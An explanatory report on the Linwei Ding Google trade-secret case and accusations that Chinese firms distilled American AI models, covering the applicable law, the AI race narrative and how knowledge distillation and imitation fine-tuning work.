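# AI trade-secret theft and distillation accusations, and how they feed the story of an AI race with China

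## What can be stolen from an AI company, and what is a race narrative?

Trade-secret theft in the AI industry means taking confidential technical information from a company that builds AI models or the machines that run them. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A company can distill a competitor's model without seeing any confidential files. Since 2024, American prosecutors, companies and officials have accused people and firms in China of both.

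Two cases stand out. A federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of copying the company's files on AI hardware and data centres. Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic and later three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. Both cases came up in April 2026 at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation", although they differ in the property involved, the law that applies and how much has been proved in court.

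### What can leak

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was a witness at the hearing. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, distinguished the AI model itself from the methods, data and hardware a company needs to make one.

A model is essentially its weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run it. The file for a leading system probably takes up several terabytes, so getting it out of a company's network is hard but possible. The thief would not need the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took, and could modify the model freely. Security people therefore generally make the weights of frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given time) their top priority to protect. Toner also listed thefts that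 have already happened, none of which involved a frontier model's weights.

Training methods are much more compact. They include the model's design, the order of the training steps, practical know-how and ideas for new research. A valuable one may fit in a single sentence, and researchers take such knowledge with them when they change employers, often legally. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information of this kind. Training data is bulkier, but it can be stolen too. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI developers.

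Designs for chips and data centres can also be stolen. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and much of what Ding copied concerned it. Toner thinks chip designs have limited use for a thief who cannot get access to a leading-edge factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those factories. A thief doesn't need a factory to use the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but the software's value still depends on having comparable chips to run it on.

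A model's outputs are an unusual thing to steal, because the company sells them. Anyone with an account can ask the model questions and save the answers. Enough answers make a training set, especially if they include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In Toner's account, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model. It cannot copy the original model in full.

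### Three routes, and the law on each

An employee who copies files already has a password, so anti-hacking law is hard to apply. Prosecutors instead charge the two federal trade-secret crimes, and the employee has normally broken a confidentiality agreement as well. An outsider who breaks in violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. If the intruder takes trade secrets, the trade-secret crimes also apply.

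It is less clear that querying a public service counts as theft. The clearest violation is of contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to attempt "model extraction" or to use outputs to develop competing models, but a court might not enforce such a clause. When Henderson and Lemley (2024) examined these restrictions in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the companies had not yet tried to enforce them. One obstacle is that federal copyright law can override contract claims over the copying of text, possibly even when the text has no human author and therefore no copyright.

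*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers the stronger laws that might apply to distillation and finds most of them inadequate. Copyright fails because an AI system cannot be an author. Patents fit poorly because a distiller does not copy the patented machinery, though the law firm Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* (2025) presents them as a defence for companies that plan ahead. Trade-secret law protects only information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and ordinary outputs go to every customer.

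The best counterargument is that distillers use networks of fake accounts to learn far more than any ordinary customer could. A loose precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a trade-secret claim go ahead over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes that were freely available online. Sokhansanj thinks it does not extend to distillation, because that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Toner is slightly more open to the idea. If distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, she says, that could perhaps count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

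Part of Sokhansanj's argument depends on distillers lacking access to full, non-public reasoning traces, which may no longer be true. He wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of such access, but allowed that it would change the answer. Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed the extraction of reasoning among the tactics of Chinese companies in their joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation (2026). If the extracted reasoning consisted of traces that the American companies keep hidden, the trade-secret argument is much stronger. The agencies, though, described the unauthorised access as a violation of terms of use.

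The remaining option is the anti-hacking law. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), users generally don't violate it just by breaking a website's terms, but they might if they get back in after the company has blocked them. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website. The fake accounts are therefore a more promising basis for a prosecution than the distillation.

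### Two federal crimes

Congress created both trade-secret crimes in 1996. The table lists their elements and maximum penalties, as given in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section and the section after it.

| | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | The defendant intends to turn the secret to the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner |
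| Harm to the owner | Not an element | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner |
| Link to commerce | Not an element | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
| Forbidden acts | Stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without authorisation, or receiving it while knowing of the theft; attempt and conspiracy also count | The same |
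| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a fine |
| Maximum for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Under § 1832, an engineer who takes Google's files to a competitor across the street commits the same crime as one who takes them to Shanghai. The destination does matter under § 1831, which refers to a "foreign instrumentality." *18 U.S.C. § 1839* defines that as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, so many private Chinese companies would not qualify.

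The Ninth Circuit's guidance for judges in the western states, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, reserves the economic espionage charge for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". Ding asked for his espionage counts to be dismissed on roughly that ground, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Chhabria said the text of § 1831 doesn't require sponsorship, only intent or knowledge of a benefit, which could be economic, reputational, strategic or tactical. But he added that the benefit had to go to the Chinese government, and that a benefit solely to China as a country, or to Ding's own finances, would not be enough.

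A jury then convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime. Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that one element but upheld the theft convictions, as reported in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

### The race narrative and securitization

The race narrative is the account of AI development as a contest between states that one side must win, so that slowing down means losing. It is separate from both crimes, neither of which depends on who is ahead in AI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), an early study of the narrative by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes three dangers that are easy to confuse. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes the supposed rivals less willing to talk and crowds out slower discussion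 of how to govern the technology. An actual race adds pressure to cut corners on safety, and a risk of conflict. If somebody wins, the winner may hold a dangerous amount of power.

For leaks, the danger from talk alone deserves the most attention. A report of theft makes people think the rival is closer than they had thought, whether or not the stolen material was useful. Race language has also become routine. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) mentions in passing that China is "narrowing the gap with the U.S. in the AI race". The narrative has some basis, since American and Chinese companies do compete and some officials on both sides think in terms of winning. The doubtful part is the inference that, because they compete, slowing down means losing.

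Securitization is an older idea, from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). To securitize an issue is to present it as an existential threat to something that must survive, and therefore to claim the right to emergency measures outside normal politics. In this field, the thing that must survive is usually the security of a state. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call making this claim a "securitizing move", which succeeds if the audience accepts it. They studied how such claims work and largely set aside whether the threats were real. People can securitize both real and imaginary dangers, so identifying a securitizing move does not establish whether the threat is real.

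The definition is also hard to meet if taken strictly. A jury trial is normal procedure, and so is a bill that goes through committee, even if the speeches about it are alarming. Some of the American response to distillation may therefore be ordinary politics.

Between them the two theories suggest four questions to put to each case:

1. Who makes the claim? A company whose model a competitor has distilled knows the most about what happened. It also stands to gain from rules that hold competitors back, which is one of Sokhansanj's worries about treating outputs as property.

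2. What do they say is under threat? Google lost files. The three agencies wrote of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is a much larger thing to lose, and it needs evidence of its own.

3. Who must be persuaded? Jurors must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A congressional committee needs a majority, and a foreign government may need only a reason to cooperate. Facts that fall well short in a courtroom can be plenty elsewhere.

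4. Which measures do they ask for? Some are modest, such as sharing information about suspicious accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) goes further and argues for sanctions, starting with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Others call for speed. The presidential memo described in GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) combined faster government use of AI with better protection against theft. It helps to check each measure against the route: a licence requirement for chips does nothing about an engineer with a personal cloud account.

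### Timeline

- March 2024: US authorities arrest Linwei Ding, a date given in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model, according to Fenwick.
- February 2026: OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, as The Next Web reported.
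- 23 April 2026: The White House releases a memo on "adversarial distillation", its term for distilling a company's model without permission, usually through disguised accounts (Just Security gives the date).
- 20 August 2026: Judge Chhabria throws out Ding's espionage convictions, a ruling dated by Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).
- September 2026: The NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns.
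- 19 October 2026: The US government sanctions five Chinese entities with links to Ding, as China Money Network reported.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department introduces a rule that tightens Chinese AI companies' access to chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

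## What did the Google engineer take, and was it espionage?

Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential Google files to a personal account. During the same months he joined one Chinese start-up and began planning another. A jury convicted him of both trade-secret theft and economic espionage. The judge later upheld the theft verdicts but threw out the espionage ones, largely because of the timing of events.

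### The copying

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Wire China, which published the fullest account of the trial, describes him as a diligent note-taker who soon wanted something else. In August 2020 he started talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies there in 2021 and early 2022. One turned him down because he lacked experience with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI companies use. Another worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure.

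Ding's successful contact was with Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that specialised in keeping data private during computation. Its chairman, Yuan Ye, spoke to Ding by video in May 2022. Ding made his first upload, of 129 files, on 21 May, and had uploaded nearly 600 files by the end of July.

The engineer copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to his own Google account. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says this helped him avoid immediate detection. A Google security witness explained at the trial that pasting the text removed the authors' identifiers and folder names that the company's monitoring software looks for.

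In June 2022 Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Two months later Yuan asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal document library and whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. That is roughly right as a statement of the law, but Ding still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

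Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors there. ChatGPT came out during the trip, and he and Yuan drew up a plan to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. In April 2023 they pitched it to three investment firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia's China arm and Sinovation Ventures. All three said no, and Sinovation wanted more technical detail. Prosecutors stressed such requests at trial, telling the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

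Ding left Rongshu in late April. He kept uploading to the account until 2 May 2023, but the charges cover only the uploads up to 17 April.

### What the files described

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Two concern the TPU, Google's own AI chip. The first covers the instructions and specifications for its main components, and the second covers the design and performance of the chips and the machines that hold them. A third category covers the software that runs TPUs and divides work among them. Two more cover machines and software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company but installs in hardware it designs. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over some work from a server's main processor and moves data quickly between machines.

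Together, the files describe how to make thousands of chips work as one computer. None of the seven categories includes a model's weights or a method for training one. Reuters reported that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. The secrets therefore had obvious commercial value in the United States as well as in China.

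News reports and official statements give very different figures for how much Ding took, because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the total he transferred. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, counts only the pages that contained trade secrets.

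| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything Ding transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Courthouse News |
| More than 1,000 files | Separate files of confidential information in his personal account, probably the same collection | US Department of Justice |
| "More than two thousand pages" (2,425) | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | US Department of Justice; exact number from The Wire China |
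| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors put to the jury as containing trade secrets | Courthouse News |
| 66 files | A later upload, in December 2023, outside the dates in the charges | The Wire China |

The alleged trade secrets made up about a twelfth of the documents and a sixth of the pages. The government did not ask the jury to treat the rest as trade secrets, though it may well have been confidential, and taking confidential material is enough to break an employment agreement.

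It is less clear whether anyone could have built much from the 105 documents. The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that someone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. The jury did not need to settle this, since a person can steal a valuable secret without being able to use it. The software designs would have been the more useful part by Helen Toner's reasoning about chips and factories, because a start-up can't manufacture a TPU. Ding himself went on to sell software for managing clusters of chips.

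### A company of his own

On 30 May 2023 Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, on behalf of a business called Zhisuan. Lu Qi, a former head of Microsoft's search engine Bing, had founded MiraclePlus in 2019, and it normally paid $300,000 for seven percent of each company it accepted. Prosecutors alleged that Ding cheated to get in. They said his product video showed technology Google had built, and that he had set up an email account to pose as one of his references, a Google vice president. When MiraclePlus asked the "vice president" for a call, Ding downloaded a voice changer. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

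He incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October. The contacts with Chinese state bodies that later mattered so much in court came in the weeks that followed:

- In early November Ding met Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai. He told Lu that it would put 10 million yuan into Zhisuan if Lu took part as well.
- The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also agreed to apply for research projects with an institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology.
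- On 17 November he circulated a presentation that cited the Chinese government's policies on developing AI.
- On 24 November he pitched Zhisuan to investors at MiraclePlus's "Demo Day". His slides named a state-owned supercomputer maker, a ministry think tank and a China Mobile research institute as prospective customers.
- In December he applied to a talent programme run by a district of Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo of 14 December proposed selling to government agencies and universities.

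Ding was open with colleagues about where the expertise came from. On 29 November he sent them a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform, followed by the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google's monitoring detected only Ding's last uploads. On 2 December, while in China, he uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him by video six days later. Ding denied that he was leaving Google and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of its information. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads. Ding then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December.

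A few days later, someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about the Demo Day pitch. Google searched its logs, found the uploads and went to the FBI, whose agents raided Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Google had other chances to catch Ding. He had asked an intern to swipe his badge while he was in Beijing, and Google has an alert for employees whose badge and computer appear to be in different places, but the company failed to act on the mismatch. Its witnesses cited the volume of data, since the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific".

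### From four counts to fourteen

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of theft. In the US Department of Justice's announcement, US Attorney Ismail Ramsey said Ding had been "secretly working to enrich himself" and two companies in China. According to the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*, the second indictment, on 4 February 2025, had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and made the new allegation that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government.

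Prosecutors now charged Ding twice for each category of secrets, once with theft and once with espionage, and listed the same dates for both. The espionage counts covered the same copying but added the allegation that he did it with a foreign government in mind.

At a hearing on 8 April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage charges go ahead, because the question at that stage was only whether the indictment described a crime. In his written ruling, Courthouse News reported, he found that the memo about selling to public bodies was enough to meet that test. He found the argument from Chinese AI policy much weaker, and it seemed "dubious" to him that Ding had meant to benefit the state rather than profit from an opportunity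 it offered.

The remark about other countries concerned why the government had brought the case, and Chhabria never made it a finding. Law360's *USA v. Ding* also records that the judge rejected Ding's post-trial claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. In their opening statement, prosecutors had told the jury that it is no crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed.

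The trial took 11 days in January 2026. Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes, and that looking for new opportunities while still employed is ordinary in Silicon Valley. They also argued that the documents were not legally secret. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and part of the information was already public in patents. This is hard to reconcile with the US Department of Justice's indictment, which says Google restricted these secrets to people whose work related to them. The defence's other main argument was that Ding did nothing with the files after uploading them. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent them to anybody or even opened them.

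The jurors took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

In official statements the next day, John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said Ding had put American technological leadership at risk. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI described the theft as part of a "high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence" and said Ding had acted "on behalf of China's government". He also called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. The phrase "on behalf of" goes further than the charges. It suggests that the government asked Ding to act, or at least knew, and the indictment alleged neither. It needed only to allege that Ding intended or knew there would be a benefit.

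### The problem with the dates

Chhabria dealt with the theft counts first, upholding them and refusing a new trial on 29 June 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him on the "overwhelming evidence" that Ding uploaded the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was then forming. That finding supported the theft convictions but complicated the rest of the case, because the government had strong evidence of a commercial motive in the same months for which it also needed to show a political one. Ding could have had both motives, so the question was whether the trial had produced any real evidence of a political one.

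Intent has to be present when a person commits the act. Every espionage count dated the act between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but the evidence that Ding was courting Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, more than four months after that period ended. To save the counts, prosecutors had to show either that he already had the state in mind in April or that he committed the crime again later, and they tried to show both.

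Prosecutors argued that Ding had carried out a plan he had held all along. One of them, Casey Boome, said a reasonable jury could find that as far back as May 2022 he intended to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese state. The argument has some merit, because juries often infer what someone intended from what the person did next, and an engineer who copies the design of a giant computing cluster may well have thought about who buys such things. But in April Ding was still at Rongshu and pitching to private investment firms. His known contacts with state bodies came in the autumn, after he had quit, founded another company and joined a start-up programme. Chhabria called the inference about his earlier intent "too great a leap" at a hearing in May 2026. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that at a second hearing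 in June he told the government it had never connected the autumn evidence to the earlier copying.

The alternative was to rely on December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his personal account to his own laptop and plainly had state customers in mind. Prosecutors described the download as another way of committing the same crime with the same secrets. Chhabria did not see how Ding could steal the files again by moving them to a different device.

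The government may have been right about the statute, which forbids unauthorised copying and the possession of stolen secrets as well as the original taking. The indictment also lists "downloaded" among the forbidden acts. But the period it charges ends on 17 April 2023, and Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences, and that they couldn't change their case after the verdict.

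On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. To acquit after a guilty verdict, a judge has to conclude that no rational jury could have found the element proved beyond reasonable doubt.

In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria also wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Even the evidence from September to December 2023 suggested only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) therefore lists the defendant's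 ineptitude, along with timing, as something that can undermine proof of intent.

This second part of the reasoning seems weaker than the argument about dates. Someone who sells a government a supercomputer makes money, but the government benefits too. The US Department of Justice said after the verdict that Ding had meant to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Chhabria himself had accepted in 2025 that an intent to provide services to public bodies could satisfy the statute. If an appeals court lets the government rely on December 2023, this part of the order may be open to challenge.

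### The sentence and the appeals

Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today (2026) reports the fine as $25,000.

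The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The acquittal came the same summer as another setback for the San Francisco prosecutors, who in July had dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against the state-owned Pangang Group, described in Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

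### Sanctions without an espionage conviction

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, including two of its investment funds. It acted under the US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023). The department had first used the act in February, against a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

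The Act does not require a link to a foreign government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) explains that it covers foreign persons who knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens the country's security, foreign policy or economy. It also covers significant financial support for such a theft. The President decides whether these conditions are met without needing a jury to agree, so Chhabria's ruling did not prevent the use of the Act.

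The Treasury's listing, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks the entities' property and prohibits all transactions with them except imports of goods. The parties have until 19 January 2027 to wind down some dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

The case against Zhisuan is plausible but weaker than Ding's conviction makes it seem. The State Department found that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from a theft "on or after January 5, 2023", the day the Act became law. That excludes the more than seven months of copying Ding did before then. Zhisuan was not incorporated until October 2023, and the trial produced no evidence that it received the files. Its clearest benefit was the seed money Ding raised by promising to replicate Google's platform. MiraclePlus is an odder target because, although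 it paid for a stake in Zhisuan, prosecutors had portrayed it at trial as one of the parties Ding deceived.

The State Department now also described the stolen material as "superintelligence" technology, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). These were the same documents about chips, network cards and data-centre software. Two months after the acquittal, the summary of a Voice of America report carried by China Money Network still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage.

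### How far the ruling goes

The court acquitted Ding of espionage because the government had not proved the intent it alleged. The acquittal does not rule out that Chinese state bodies were interested in his work or that the files reached someone else. By Ding's own account, a state-owned company was ready to invest in the work. His convictions for stealing Google's trade secrets to benefit himself and his company still stand.

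The case is therefore decent evidence about company security. A mid-level engineer used a notes app to take thousands of pages over about a year, and Google discovered most of this only after an outsider got in touch. But the case is poor evidence about how far China has advanced in AI, because nobody showed that a Chinese company built anything with the documents. A successful government appeal could restore the finding that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, but the trial record would still contain no proof that the state received anything from him.

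## How does distillation work, and how much can it copy?

Ding copied documents about the machines that train AI models. Distillation copies the behaviour of a finished model, and companies first used it to make smaller versions of their own models. The version that American companies complain about is cruder, because an outsider sees only the text a model produces. In experiments, models that were already capable have gained a lot of narrow skill from distillation, while weak ones have gained very little. Nobody has measured how much distillation has added to the leading Chinese models. The most careful guess so far is that it lets a developer use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

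### The original method

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described what became the standard form of distillation. The three worked at Google, which could use a very large model during training but needed a small, fast one to serve its users. They trained the small model on the probabilities the large one gave to each possible answer, as well as on the right answers.

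Suppose a teacher network labels a photo of a BMW by giving every possible label a probability. "Garbage truck" gets a tiny probability, but still one many times higher than "carrot" gets. An ordinary training label contains only the word "BMW", whereas the teacher's probabilities also show that a car is more like a truck than like a vegetable. Hinton and colleagues call these probabilities soft targets.

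The trouble is that a confident teacher puts its wrong answers so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Temperature solves this. The network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each label i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. If the scores are 10 for BMW, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, then at T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order hasn't changed, but the differences between the wrong answers are now large enough to learn from.

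Training then has four steps:

1. Run the examples through the teacher at a high temperature and keep its probabilities, p.
2. Run the same examples through the student at the same temperature and measure how far its probabilities are from p.
3. Where correct labels y exist, also measure the student's error on them at a temperature of 1.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two errors.

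In symbols, the student minimises this loss:

L = λ T² H(p, q at temperature T) + (1 − λ) H(y, q at temperature 1)

Here H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q matches p, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher. A higher temperature scales the soft targets' effect on the weights by 1/T², and the factor T² cancels this.

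The researchers tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network trained only on the correct labels made 146 errors on the test images. The large teacher network made 67, and the small network made 74 when it was trained by distillation. The researchers also removed every 3 from the student's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. After they corrected the student's bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

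Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as a common part of training the year's frontier models, including versions in which a model learns from itself.

### What an outsider can do with text

To use that loss, a trainer needs p, the teacher's probability for every option. In a language model, the options are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary before it writes the next one. The model's owner can record these probabilities, but a customer normally sees only the token the model picked.

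In his Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, says this makes distillation in the technical sense impossible for an ordinary customer. He thinks "synthetic data" better describes what the Chinese companies allegedly collected.

The simplest way to use the text is to fine-tune on it. The developer collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then trains its own model to predict the answers token by token. In the loss above, this replaces the teacher's probabilities with a 1 for the token that appeared and a 0 for all the others, as if a person had written the answer. The student can still learn a good deal, but each example contains less information than it would with the teacher's probabilities.

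Reasoning traces are better training material than answers alone. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about method, while the trace can show thousands of tokens of working. Lambert wrote later in 2026, in a reply to the technology analyst Ben Thompson titled *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. That is one reason American companies now hide the traces.

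A third possibility is to use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and the score becomes a reward in the student's training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that this is worth doing when grading takes a very capable model, as in judging whether a program still works properly after being translated into another programming language, but not when it takes no expertise, as in checking a sum. CNAS also mentions a simpler use of the stronger model, to remove errors and duplicates from existing training data.

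Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude for grading. Lambert doubts that this made much difference. There were few samples, graders are unreliable, and he thinks the strongest models cost too much to use this way.

### How much transfers in experiments

The best-known early test was discouraging. In 2023 several groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some announced that they had nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by building their own imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (weights) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that other people had shared or collected.

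Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the imitation's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the original base models, and sometimes worse.

The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. The imitation model's answers had the same confident tone as ChatGPT's but were often wrong.

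Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning the base model to imitate ChatGPT broadly lowered its score to 15. But when Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test, it scored 27. They concluded that developers should focus on improving base models, since fine-tuning mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already contains.

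DeepSeek got much better results from the method two years later, using its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. Three-quarters of the samples were maths and code. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved on a first attempt. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, which is trial and error with rewards for correct answers.

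| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B after distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B after distillation | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B after distillation | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

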